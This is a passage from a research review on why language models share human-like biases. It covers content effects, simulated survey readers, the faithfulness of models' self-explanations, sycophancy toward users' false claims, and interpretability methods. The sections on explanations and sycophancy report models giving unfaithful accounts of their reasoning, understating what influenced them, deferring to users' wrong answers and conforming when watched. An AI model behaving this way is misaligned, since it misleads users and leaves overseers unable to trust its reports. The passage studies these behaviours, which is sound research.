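People and models might also share a bias because it helps both with their tasks. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) raised this possibility for a different bias, the content effect, in which an argument's believability changes how people judge its logic. For example, many people accept the invalid argument that all students read and some people who read write essays, so some students write essays. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same invalid form, that all students read and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors.

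The first version of the study, from July 2022, had no human participants. A later version compared five models, all now old, with 625 people, plus another 360 for one of its three tasks. The easiest task asked participants to complete sentences such as "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are…", where the logical answer is false in the real world. Both people and models did well, and content had no reliable effect on their accuracy. The next task asked them to judge whether arguments like the one about students were valid, and both people and all five models were more accurate when the logical answer was also believable.

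The hardest task was the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards and a rule, such as "any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other", and choose which cards to turn over to check the rule. If the cards show D, F, 3 and 7, the correct choice is D and 7, but many people choose D and 3. Earlier studies had found that people do much better with a familiar rule, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol. In this study, realistic rules clearly helped people and three of the models, and the advantage was borderline in the other two models. People still did no better than chance overall. Only the slowest 15% beat chance, and only on realistic rules.

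Lampinen and colleagues proposed two possible origins for the shared bias. One is that models may have copied it from text written by people who reason this way. I call this imitation, and use the word only to mean copying a human mistake.

 

Alternatively, people and models may have developed the bias separately, which is called convergence. Most of the situations people reason about and most of the text a model has to predict are believable, so relying on believability usually helps both. A model could therefore develop the bias without copying human errors.

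The mistakes on the card task are slight evidence against pure imitation. People typically chose the two cards that the rule mentions. The models made this mistake less often, and more often chose a card to which the rule doesn't apply. However, with a different scoring method, the models' errors were closer to people's in some cases. Post-training seems an unlikely source of the bias, because PaLM 2-L and an instruction-tuned version of it performed similarly in the only direct comparison available.

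In more recent work on the mechanism, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on arguments from a set of 1,280. Qwen2.5-32B recognised 100% of valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61% of those with false ones. It correctly rejected 98% of invalid arguments with false conclusions and 68% of those with true ones. The average of the two gaps, 0.35, measures the content effect. With step-by-step reasoning, the effect fell to 0.10 in this model and from 0.21 to 0.01 in the newer Qwen3-14B.

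The researchers then compared the network's internal activity before the answers "valid" and "invalid". They took the average difference as a direction in the space of possible activity, and found a direction for "true" and "false" in the same way. The two directions were quite similar, with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction. Adding the truth direction to the network's activity during the logic task could reverse its answer about whether an argument was valid. A correction designed to separate truth from validity reduced the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B from 0.35 to 0.07. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) also reduced content effects by altering internal activity.

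This mechanism is fairly well supported, but its origin is unknown. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that most valid arguments in the training text also have true premises, so the text gives models few examples in which validity and truth differ. Their account of the mechanism is also incomplete, because step-by-step reasoning shrank the content effect without making the two directions reliably less similar.

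Their conjecture is a convergence account, even though it appeals to the training text, because it describes a regularity in sound arguments, not in human mistakes. The same distinction applies to the repetition effect. Writers may repeat true statements more often than false ones, in which case a model can predict text better by treating repetition as a sign of truth. Or the text may show people believing what they keep hearing, whether or not it is true. Training small models on artificial text could separate these possibilities. If repeated statements in the text are more often correct but nobody in it changes their mind, convergence predicts a repetition effect and imitation does not. If repetition is unrelated to correctness but characters regularly come to believe repeated claims, the predictions are reversed.

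## Questioning the model about meaning

If a meaning explanation is right, it should also predict how the model answers other questions that contain the same words. To check this, researchers first measure the model's opinions of the people and things the message mentions, and use them to predict which wordings will persuade the model more. Then they reword the message without changing its central claim and compare the model's ratings with the predictions. This method, called conversational probing, needs no access to the network or the training text, so it also works on commercial models.

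Griffin and colleagues suggested a test of this kind for their news study but did not run one, so it is a good case to work through.

### Human readers of a slanted news item

The human experiment behind it comes from Bos, Schemer and colleagues' *The effects of populism as a social identity frame* (2020). In early 2017 they showed each of 7,286 people in 15 countries one of four versions of an invented news item, in which a fictional foundation warned that purchasing power would fall. One version gave only the facts. The other three described hard-working citizens as victims and blamed politicians, immigrants or both.

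After reading the article, people rated on seven-point scales how much they agreed that the economy would soon decline and that policy had to change to protect purchasing power. The average of the two ratings is the persuasion score. People also rated how willing they were to share the article, discuss it with a friend or sign a petition, and these three ratings make up the mobilisation score. Before reading, everyone had rated statements such as "I never received what I in fact deserved", which measure relative deprivation, the feeling that society treats one unfairly.

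Bos and colleagues expected the article to be more persuasive when it blamed either politicians or immigrants, since people tend to side with their own group when another group threatens it. Blaming politicians raised persuasion by 0.079 points, but blaming immigrants lowered it by 0.118.

### The simulated readers

Griffin and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt that looked like a half-completed survey. It contained a respondent's age, country, politics and answers about deprivation, then one of the four articles, then a single statement with a blank for the rating. They planned to simulate 7,286 readers but reached their monthly usage limit after 2,153. The table shows eight of the twelve influence effects they tested. Neither people nor GPT-3 showed any of the other four, all of which concern whether deprivation changes the effect of blame.

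| Effect | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blaming politicians, on persuasion | +0.079 | +0.478 |
| Blaming immigrants, on persuasion | −0.118 | −0.927 |
| Extra effect of blaming both, on persuasion | −0.140 (not significant) | +0.541 |
| Blaming politicians, on mobilisation | +0.037 (not significant) | +0.463 |
| Blaming immigrants, on mobilisation | −0.243 | −1.090 |
| Extra effect of blaming both, on mobilisation | +0.146 (not significant) | +0.324 |
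| Deprivation × blaming politicians, on mobilisation | +0.062 | 0.000 (not significant) |
| Deprivation × blaming immigrants, on mobilisation | +0.086 | −0.025 (not significant) |

Of the twelve effects, four were absent in both people and GPT-3, three were present in both with the same sign, two appeared only in people, and three appeared only in GPT-3. No effect was significant in both with opposite signs. The match is weaker than these counts suggest, because two of the three shared effects are the same reaction to blaming immigrants, measured on different scales. The shared effects therefore amount to two findings: blaming politicians helped the article and blaming immigrants hurt it.

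GPT-3 also exaggerated both findings, by a factor of six for politicians and eight for immigrants. The gap is even wider in standard deviations, because GPT-3's persuasion ratings varied only about half as much as people's. For politicians, the effect was 0.66 standard deviations in GPT-3 and 0.06 in people; for immigrants, it was 1.29 and 0.09. Newer models also exaggerate effects. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) simulated news framing on crime, terrorism, health care and economic stimulus. The relative pattern of effects in a Qwen model correlated at 0.85 with the human one, but the average effect was 0.64 standard deviations in the model and 0.10 in people. A better method of simulating respondents reduced the exaggeration without removing it. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*,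 found that models reproduced the direction of several human effects but not reliably their size. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses proposals to use simulations mainly for relative information, such as which of several messages works best. Predictions from conversational probing should likewise concern the order of the wordings more than the number of points between them.

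The missing interaction with deprivation is harder to dismiss as a matter of scale. Among people, the anti-immigrant article reduced willingness to act in most readers, but not in the most aggrieved fifth. GPT-3 did not show this difference. One possible reason is that Griffin and colleagues drew each simulated reader's deprivation score independently of that reader's politics. The article also didn't reduce willingness to act among the 18% of human readers who placed themselves on the far right, so grievance may work partly through political affiliation, and the simulation removed the link between the two.

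The result is also roughly what we would expect if GPT-3 responded to "politicians" and "immigrants" in much the same way whichever reader it was simulating. The results by nationality are also consistent with this. Differences between countries in the simulated ratings were about a tenth the size of the human ones and did not correlate with them, though GPT-3 was given every article in English while people read it in their own language. A fixed meaning of the words could produce this uniformity, but so could a habit from post-training.

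### Designing the missing test

The opinion survey that Griffin and colleagues suggested would test whether the word "politician" leads the model to predict harm. OpenAI has retired GPT-3, so a researcher would first have to show that a current model responds to the articles as GPT-3 did.

The survey should ask about expected harm rather than dislike, because someone can dislike politicians and still think they have little influence on prices. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) offers a template. It used 15 prompts per public figure to ask for commentary, then had another model score the sentiment of the replies. For the news study, the prompts would instead ask what usually happens to household incomes when politicians, or immigrants, become more involved in the economy.

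Standard questionnaires can mismeasure a model's opinions because their purpose is obvious. According to *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), models recognise what is being measured and give socially desirable answers. It is safer to include indirect tasks, such as having the model continue a neutral story in which a politician changes a tax. The survey should also run in a separate conversation, because a model's earlier answers influence its later ones, an effect studied in *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026). The model should play the same respondent in the survey as in the experiment, because the role can change its answers. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), telling models to answer as a member of the group that speaks Straattaal reduced the difference in social class they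 perceived between two varieties of Dutch by about 12 points.

Politicians and immigrants alone cannot test the explanation, because they differ in so many ways that almost any theory would fit two results. A better experiment would blame perhaps thirty groups in turn, including bankers, nurses, farmers and weather forecasters. For each group $g$, let $\Delta_g$ be the change in the model's rating of the forecast when the article blames that group, $H_g$ the harm the model expects from the group, and $O_g$ how offensive it rates an article that blames the group. The researcher then fits

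$$\Delta_g = a + b\,H_g + c\,O_g$$

The meaning explanation predicts a clearly positive $b$, so the slump should become more believable as the model expects more harm from the group. If the model only rates hostile text as less believable, $c$ should be negative and $b$ close to zero. To distinguish these explanations, the list must include groups for which low expected harm doesn't coincide with high hostility. For example, blaming weather forecasters for falling purchasing power is implausible but hardly offensive.

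The researcher should also analyse the rating of belief in the slump separately, because the proposed explanation concerns only the forecast. The persuasion score averages that rating with support for new policies, and an article that blames politicians is an argument for new policies whether or not the reader believes the forecast. Griffin and colleagues published results only for the combined score.

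Models can respond very differently to a question when its wording changes but its meaning doesn't. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), option B made up 4.3% of responses to one version of a choice and 68.8% of responses to a logically equivalent version. Models can also miss small rewordings that do change the meaning. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes a study by Schröder and colleagues in which people adjusted their judgments of moral scenarios after such rewordings, while models gave nearly identical ratings. The experiment therefore needs several paraphrases of every article, to measure how much ratings change when only the wording does. It also needs a version with suffering citizens and no culprit, because Bos and colleagues introduced the victims and the blame together and could not separate their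 effects.

Some variants would distinguish the explanations particularly well:

| Article | If expected harm matters | If the model marks down hostile text |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters will cause the slump | Slump less believable | Little change |
| Politicians will cause a rise in purchasing power | Rise less believable | Little change |
| Nobody is to blame for the slump, but an unrelated paragraph insults immigrants | Little change | Slump less believable |

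Even a good fit across thirty groups would only be a correlation. A stronger test would be to change the model's opinion. The researcher could add a passage about a country whose politicians have managed the economy well for decades, check in a separate conversation that this lowers the expected harm, and see whether the advantage of blaming politicians shrinks. If the opinion changes but the advantage stays the same, the meaning explanation is probably wrong.

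### Matching signs and different causes

The article was less persuasive to both GPT-3 and people when it blamed immigrants, but not necessarily for the same reason. Bos and colleagues suggested that readers may have thought the accusation far-fetched and argued against it in their heads. Or readers may have agreed privately and given a more respectable answer. A third suggestion, that mainly tolerant readers turned against the article, fits less well, because the effect of blaming immigrants on persuasion did not depend on where readers placed themselves between left and right.

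A language model could have a counterpart to each of these, and its training adds another possibility. Developers train models to avoid hostile text about minorities, and text-davinci-003 had gone through preference training. It may have given low ratings after an anti-immigrant article because agreeable, inoffensive answers had earned higher scores, regardless of what it would otherwise have predicted about the economy. A survey of the model's opinions could easily miss this. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, notes that several studies found left-libertarian views in instruction-tuned models, so a current model would probably describe immigrants favourably. The same training could have produced both the favourable description and the low rating, without one causing the other. The unrelated insult in the table is meant to distinguish this explanation from one in which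 a favourable view of immigrants caused the low rating.

The published coefficients give some reason to doubt that expected harm fully explains the effect of blaming politicians. If the four groups of simulated readers were about equal in size, blaming politicians raised GPT-3's persuasion score by about 0.21 when the article left immigrants out and by about 0.75 when it blamed them too. Expected harm from politicians should raise the score in both articles, but it doesn't explain why the increase was more than three times as large in one. Perhaps sharing the blame made the accusation against immigrants seem less hostile, or more credible. In people, blaming politicians raised the score by 0.149 when the article blamed them alone and by almost nothing when it blamed both groups, though this difference was not statistically reliable. So blaming politicians may have increased persuasion in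 GPT-3 and in people for different reasons.

Researchers could look for counter-arguing more directly by having both people and the model write down their thoughts as they read. People's notes are an imperfect record of their thinking, but the model's notes are a record of its thinking only to the extent that the reasons it gives match what produced its answer.

### What a model's own reasons are worth

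A researcher can ask a model why it distrusted an article, but the reply may be plausible without being faithful, meaning that it sounds reasonable but does not reflect what determined the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that prompting for an explanation may also influence the decision, so it is best to collect the model's rating first and ask for reasons afterwards, in a copy of the conversation.

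Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured faithfulness by how well explanations help to predict a model's other answers. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a certain patient has heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation. A second model then guessed how the first would answer about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. If the guesses are right with frequency $A_0$ without the explanation and $A_1$ with it, the gain is

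$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, the gain is 20%, because it removed a fifth of the errors. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's gain was between 11% and 37%. But 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models guessed wrong.

The average gain was much larger for predictions of diabetes (42.8%) than for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit (6.0%). In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let the car kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The group that would be harmed had determined its choice, but its explanation left this out. This is a concern for the news study, which also tests how the identity of a group changes a model's answer.

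Some of the gain could come from any sensible explanation, whichever model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The average gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. Models therefore seem to have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack, but other models' explanations provide most of the same predictive value.

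Models also tend to understate how much an input affects them. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) compared how much models predicted an additional image or text would change their answers with how much it did. For two models, the researchers repeated the comparison with four other wordings of the question. The actual change was larger than predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons and smaller in 4. When the researchers removed a remark that an unchanged answer was normal, the median predicted change on one dataset rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. A model's report that an article's tone did not affect it is therefore weak evidence, and depends partly on how the researcher asked. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found a similar problem in models' reports of their internal states, which changed with the framing of the situation while the state itself stayed the same.

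Training can make such reports much more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", and asked whether and how its answer would change without the hint. Before training, the model got the whole prediction right 8.9% of the time. It rarely reported that a hint had mattered, although the hint mattered in about half the cases. After training on examples, a copy of the model was right 83.4% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, given the same training, predicted Qwen's answers correctly 58.1% of the time.

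In a harder task, the model had to predict the result of activation patching, in which researchers replace a signal inside the network with the corresponding signal from another run and check whether the answer changes. Training raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 64.0%, compared with 54.1% for Llama. So the network contains usable information about its own workings that ordinary prompts do not elicit.

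But a model can detect an influence on its answer without mentioning it in its explanation. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted either a stray word or someone's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into questions for two small models. They measured the correlation between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the model's explanation mentioned it. Supervised training taught the models to recognise which insertions had changed their answers, but the models still wrote in their explanations that the word had no effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate mentions raised the correlation for stray words to 0.536 in Llama and 0.404 in Qwen. For opinions, the paper reports correlations of 0.664 in Llama and 0.607 in Qwen after both supervised training and reinforcement learning.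 These figures match to three decimals, which may be a reporting error.

The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but poorly to new kinds of influence. After training on stray words, Llama reached a correlation of only 0.178 on opinions, and Qwen showed no transfer. Cheah and colleagues also judged influence by the answers the models had given before training, so some of the gain may come from changed answers rather than better explanations. The poor transfer suggests that a model for the news study would need training on framing effects in particular. The training examples would have to come from experiments that had already measured those effects, so the trained model could extend the experiments to new articles but not replace them.

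Without such training, a model's explanation is still useful as a source of hypotheses. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edited a text to change their own verdict on it, and the researchers checked whether the verdict changed. Success rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, though Mayne and colleagues found no clear benefit of size among commercial models. A researcher could use the same task with the anti-immigrant article, asking the model for the smallest edit that would make the forecast more believable to it and then testing the edited article in fresh conversations. If the model removes an insult and the ratings recover, aversion to hostile text becomes a more likely explanation. If it keeps the insult but adds evidence that immigration lowers wages, and the ratings recover, the model probably found the accusation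 far-fetched.

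## Varying who makes the claim and who sees the answer

In factual sycophancy, a language model adopts a user's false claim that it would otherwise reject. For example, many models give up a correct answer and choose B when a user writes "I believe the answer is B". Training may have taught the model to please users, or the model may treat the claim as evidence and give it too much weight. Asking the model why it chose B is of limited use, since models often leave such influences out of their accounts. To distinguish these explanations, researchers can instead keep the claim the same and change who makes it and who will see the answer.

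### The case for approval-seeking

Preference training can teach a model to agree with users, because raters may prefer answers that match their own views. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) formalize this argument in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. The argument implies that a model would give a claim extra weight because the user made it, whatever the claim's merits.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and then showed them another model's reasoning for a different answer. GPT-4.1 dropped a correct answer in 23.5% of cases when this reasoning arrived as the user's reply, and in 13.4% when it judged the two answers side by side. Seven of the eight models were easier to persuade in conversation. A bare "The answer should be C" also persuaded the model more often than full reasoning did (84.5% of cases against 56.1%), which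 is hard to explain if models weigh evidence. But the prompts with full reasoning also told the model to consider its own earlier analysis, and the bare assertion did not.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts containing no opinion, a named third party's opinion or the user's opinion, and measured changes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. In the small model Llama-3.2-3B, the third party's opinion had almost no effect (−0.08), and replacing the third party's name with "I" added 0.62. In GPT-4o mini, the third party's opinion added 0.32, and the switch to "I" added only another 0.08. Attributing the opinion to the user instead of a third party therefore accounted for nearly all of the effect in Llama-3.2-3B and a small part of it in GPT-4o mini.

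Users' claims about their own expertise also seem to have little effect on models' answers. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's stated expertise had a negligible effect. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 models on 42,000 factual questions and similarly found that whether the user claimed or denied being an expert changed average accuracy by at most two percentage points. An expert's opinion is better evidence than a novice's, so this counts against the view that models weigh evidence sensibly, although a model cannot check whether a user is an expert.

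Of the wordings that Seo and colleagues tried, "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" had the largest effect. With a wrong answer in place of X, it lowered accuracy from 57% to 28%, while attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered it by 16 points. The larger drop may not reflect a strong social effect, because the wording also changes the question. The prompt has already stated what "we" think, so repeating X is a valid reply.

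### The same claim from different sources

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that the usual account puts too much emphasis on the user, and that factual sycophancy is a failure of in-context updating, the process by which models revise answers because of information in the prompt. They tested four frontier models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in many fields. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly on its own, then added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, picked as most plausible.

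The sentence attributed this answer to the user, a neutral third party such as a friend, an expert such as a professor, a reference work, or several sources in agreement. In another version, the model called a lookup tool, which returned the wrong answer. Every kind of source changed some answers. Models followed the user more often than the neutral third party, and credible sources far more often than either. The tool's result was especially influential, and in most models a user's report of the same result was nearly as influential.

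The researchers also varied the source's stated accuracy, setting it at 20%, 50% or 90%. Models adopted the source's answer more often as the stated accuracy rose, which approval-seeking alone does not predict.

However, in most of these prompts the professor's answer is reported in the user's own message, and someone who mentions a professor's answer probably leans towards it. Atwell and colleagues make the same point about their third-party condition. A model could therefore follow the professor as a way of agreeing with the user. To separate the two influences, Shapira and colleagues had the user endorse one wrong answer and another source endorse a different one, and swapped the two answers across trials. When models changed their answer, they gave the more trustworthy source's answer more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin.

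Models move further toward an answer when the user suggests it than when a neutral third party does. "I believe the answer is B" and "a friend thought the answer was B" are about equally weak evidence, so approval-seeking explains this difference better than it explains the rest of the effect.

### Changing the audience

The user both makes the claim and reads the answer. To separate these roles, Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

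Models that ignored the instructions would have produced the same result, so Shapira and colleagues asked the models who would receive the answer and added a second task in which the audience mattered. In one version, choosing RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4. In other versions, SAFE always earned more than RELAY, to catch models that chose RELAY whenever the user would receive the response. They report that the models correctly identified the audience and used this information when it was relevant.

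The result is weaker than it looks because the prompt in both conditions said that the score depended only on factual correctness, which removed much of the incentive to please a user who is watching. A stronger test would add a condition in which the user's rating determines the score. The models also replied with a single letter, so they could not partly agree out of politeness, as they could in a longer reply.

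An audience does affect models when there is no correct answer. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard's distinction between informational conformity, where people follow others who may know better, and normative conformity, where they follow others to be accepted or avoid conflict. Six models voted on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room, after the prompt had assigned them a preference and told them that their colleagues preferred the other fruit. Four models switched to the other fruit more often when the vote was public than when it was secret, and five switched more often when the vote would count in a performance review.

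Seo and colleagues found that adding "I will be evaluating your response" made little difference on factual questions. Approval may therefore matter mainly when a model can't choose its answer by accuracy, as with the fruit.

Even a firm finding that the audience makes no difference would not show where a model learned to defer. Preference training could have taught it to rely heavily on whatever the prompt asserts, regardless of who sees the answer. Shapira and colleagues dispute how others describe sycophancy, but they do not deny that it may originate in training for approval.

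### Resisting users and accepting corrections

If sycophancy is part of in-context updating, models that resist users should also tend to resist reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues tested this with prompts that endorsed a different answer from the model's initial one. The model's answer was right in half of the questions, and the endorsed answer was right in the other half.

| Model | Adopts the user's suggestion | Adopts a credible source's suggestion |
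|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 would score much better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also failed to adopt many good corrections. It also distinguished less between a credible source and the user. Its odds of adopting a suggestion were only 1.4 times higher when the suggestion came from the credible source, compared with about 14 times higher for Sonnet 5. The percentages combine helpful and harmful changes, so they measure how easily a model changes its answer rather than how well it judges when to do so.

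Opus 5 may be more confident in its answers, which would make it less likely to accept any claim. Shapira and colleagues therefore also compared each model before and after measures to reduce sycophancy. They used system prompts that discouraged deference and, for two open models, activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the network's internal activity. Models that became less likely to follow the user also became less likely to follow credible sources. The correlation between the two drops was 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

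The wording of the system prompts may have inflated these correlations. One prompt told the model to treat the user's claims as hypotheses to evaluate. A professor's opinion usually appeared in the user's message, so a model that followed this instruction had reason to doubt the user's report of that opinion too.

Seo and colleagues' results also suggest the trade-off is avoidable. In most of the model families they tested, larger models were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer and more likely to accept a correct one.

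### Removing a thousand weights

Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared cause inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, they collected 512 cases in which it had given in to a user who endorsed a wrong answer or doubted the right one. They wanted to find weights without which these sycophantic answers would become less likely. Let $\ell$ be the loss, which rises as an answer becomes less likely. Setting a weight $w$ to zero changes the loss by approximately

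$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

A weight's pruning score is the average of this quantity over the 512 cases. A weight with a high score may also matter for other tasks, so the researchers averaged the absolute value of the same quantity over 512 ordinary questions and instructions. They protected the weights with the highest averages on that set, ranked the others by pruning score and set the top 1,000 to zero, about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen. None of the examples used to choose the weights involved experts, reference works or tools.

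After the removal, users changed Llama's answer in 37.5% of cases on new questions with the same kinds of prompts, down from 57.4%. When users pushed back after the model had answered, the rate fell from 84.7% to 48.6%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The removal mostly preserved general ability: Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, went from 57.0% to 57.7%, though Qwen's fell from 67.9% to 64.3%. One of the system prompts reduced Llama's sycophancy further, to 21.8%, but its MMLU score dropped to 35.9%.

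The removal also weakened updating from reliable sources. The table shows how much the log-odds of an answer rose when the prompt endorsed it.

| Endorsement | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source, wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User, correct answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
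| Reliable source, correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Qwen, the effect of a user's wrong answer fell by 42% and that of a reliable source's correct answer by 25%. In Llama, the useful effect of the source's correct answer fell more (53%) than the harmful effect of the user's wrong answer (35%).

The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights selected this way, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen were also in the original set. Repeating the original selection with new examples of sycophancy gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, while a selection based on recalling facts gave 1% or less. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) also found that the two behaviours rely on overlapping parts of the network, and its attempt to steer them separately brought only modest gains. The overlap does not seem to extend to other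 kinds of sycophancy. Removing the weights did not consistently reduce models' praise for users' work or their approval of users' personal conduct.

The shared weights may do something simpler than assess evidence. In Llama, removing them reduced the effect of endorsing an answer by 35 to 53%, but reduced the effect of merely doubting the model's answer by only 11 to 17%. This may be because some of these weights carry an option named in the prompt into the answer, no matter who named it. Qwen showed no such difference. A mechanism that overrates every claim would produce both sycophancy and useful updating, so shared weights are not evidence that the model gives a user's claims the right amount of influence.

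### How far a claim should move an answer

Bayes' rule provides a standard for the right amount. Suppose a question has $k$ options, and a source picks the correct one with probability $a$ and spreads its errors evenly over the others. When the source endorses an option, the odds that this option is correct should be multiplied by

$$L = \frac{(k-1)\,a}{1-a}$$

Suppose a question has ten options, as many in MMLU-Pro do. The model assigns 90% probability to its own answer, C, and 4% to B, and then a source endorses B. If the source is right 20% of the time, $L$ is 2.25 and B rises to 9%. If it is right half the time, B rises to 27%. If it is right 90% of the time, $L$ is 81, B rises to 77% and the model should switch. If C was correct, switching was a reasonable mistake. Shapira and colleagues also judge an update by the support available at the time, regardless of whether the new answer turns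 out to be right.

The result also depends on which wrong answers the source tends to give. The experiment with frontier models used an especially tempting wrong answer, which a fallible source would choose more often than other wrong answers. If half of the source's errors fall on B, then $L$ is only 18 for a source that is right 90% of the time. The probability of B rises to 43%, and the model should keep C. It is therefore unclear whether following such a source in the experiment was reasonable.

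Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared models with this standard. They asked models two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, then showed them advice from another model whose accuracy was stated. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its earlier answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule required, while supporting advice raised it by only about 1.1 times the right amount. For example, a model that is 80% sure should drop to 63% when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. An overreaction of 2.58 times would take it to about 37% and reverse its choice. Since the adviser was another model, seeking the user's approval is not an obvious explanation.

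A user who writes "I believe the answer is B" doesn't state their accuracy, but the formula can show what accuracy a model's reaction implies. In Llama, a user's endorsement raised the log-odds of a wrong answer by 5.59, which multiplies the odds by about 270. With four options, this would be appropriate for a user who is right 99% of the time. However, a model's raw probabilities are often too extreme. Kumaran and colleagues had to divide Gemma's internal scores by 3.3 to make its confidence match its accuracy. If the same correction applied to Llama, the implied accuracy would be about 64%, which could be reasonable for someone who volunteers an answer. Llama's probabilities would need their own calibration before we could measure how much it overweights users' answers.

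*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) reduces this problem by using claims on which a user is unlikely to have evidence that the model lacks, so the user's opinion should make almost no difference to the belief the model expresses. The study used prompts expressing different degrees of belief in 349 claims and measured how far the belief expressed in models' replies moved with the user's. A score of 20 means that the model's expressed belief moved about a fifth as far as the user's, in log-odds. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored close to zero in conversation, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 28. Every model scored higher when users assigned a task that took the claim for granted. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19, and the developers' current flagship models ranged from 17 to 70. This increase fits neither explanation particularly well, because a model can carry out a task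 on a false premise without flattering anyone or revising its estimate.

An experiment could isolate the user's special influence by giving the user and a third party the same track record. Each might answer ten questions earlier in the conversation and get three right. If the model only weighs evidence, it should discount their next claims equally. If it still follows the user more often, the difference measures the user's influence beyond the evidence.

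## Tracing the effect through the network

Varying the prompt shows which inputs change a model's answer, but a mechanistic explanation must also describe the steps between input and answer. Shapira and colleagues found a thousand weights on which sycophancy partly depends, but a list of weights doesn't show what information passes through them or in what order. Researchers find this out by following the information across tokens and layers and altering it along the way. They need access to the network's internal activity, so nearly all of this work uses small open models.

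### How information moves between tokens

Current language models are transformers, networks that keep a long list of numbers for each token in the input. At first the list represents only the token itself. Each layer then adds its output to these numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which the layers communicate. After the final layer, the model predicts the next token from the last token's residual stream. An answer that the user names early in the prompt can therefore affect the reply only if the network carries information about it to the last token.

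Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, has 32 layers with 32 heads in each. At each position, a head scores only the current token and those before it, then converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. It collects information from those tokens in proportion to their shares and adds it to the residual stream at the current position.

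Elhage and colleagues point out that one part of an attention head determines which tokens it attends to, and a separable part determines what it copies from them. A head can therefore start copying a wrong answer just because its attention has moved to another token, without any change in how it copies.

### Reading and replacing internal activity

The model's last step gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The logit lens applies this step early, to the residual stream in the middle of the network. If the result already favours option B, B is present at that layer in a form the last step can use. The method can miss information present in other forms.

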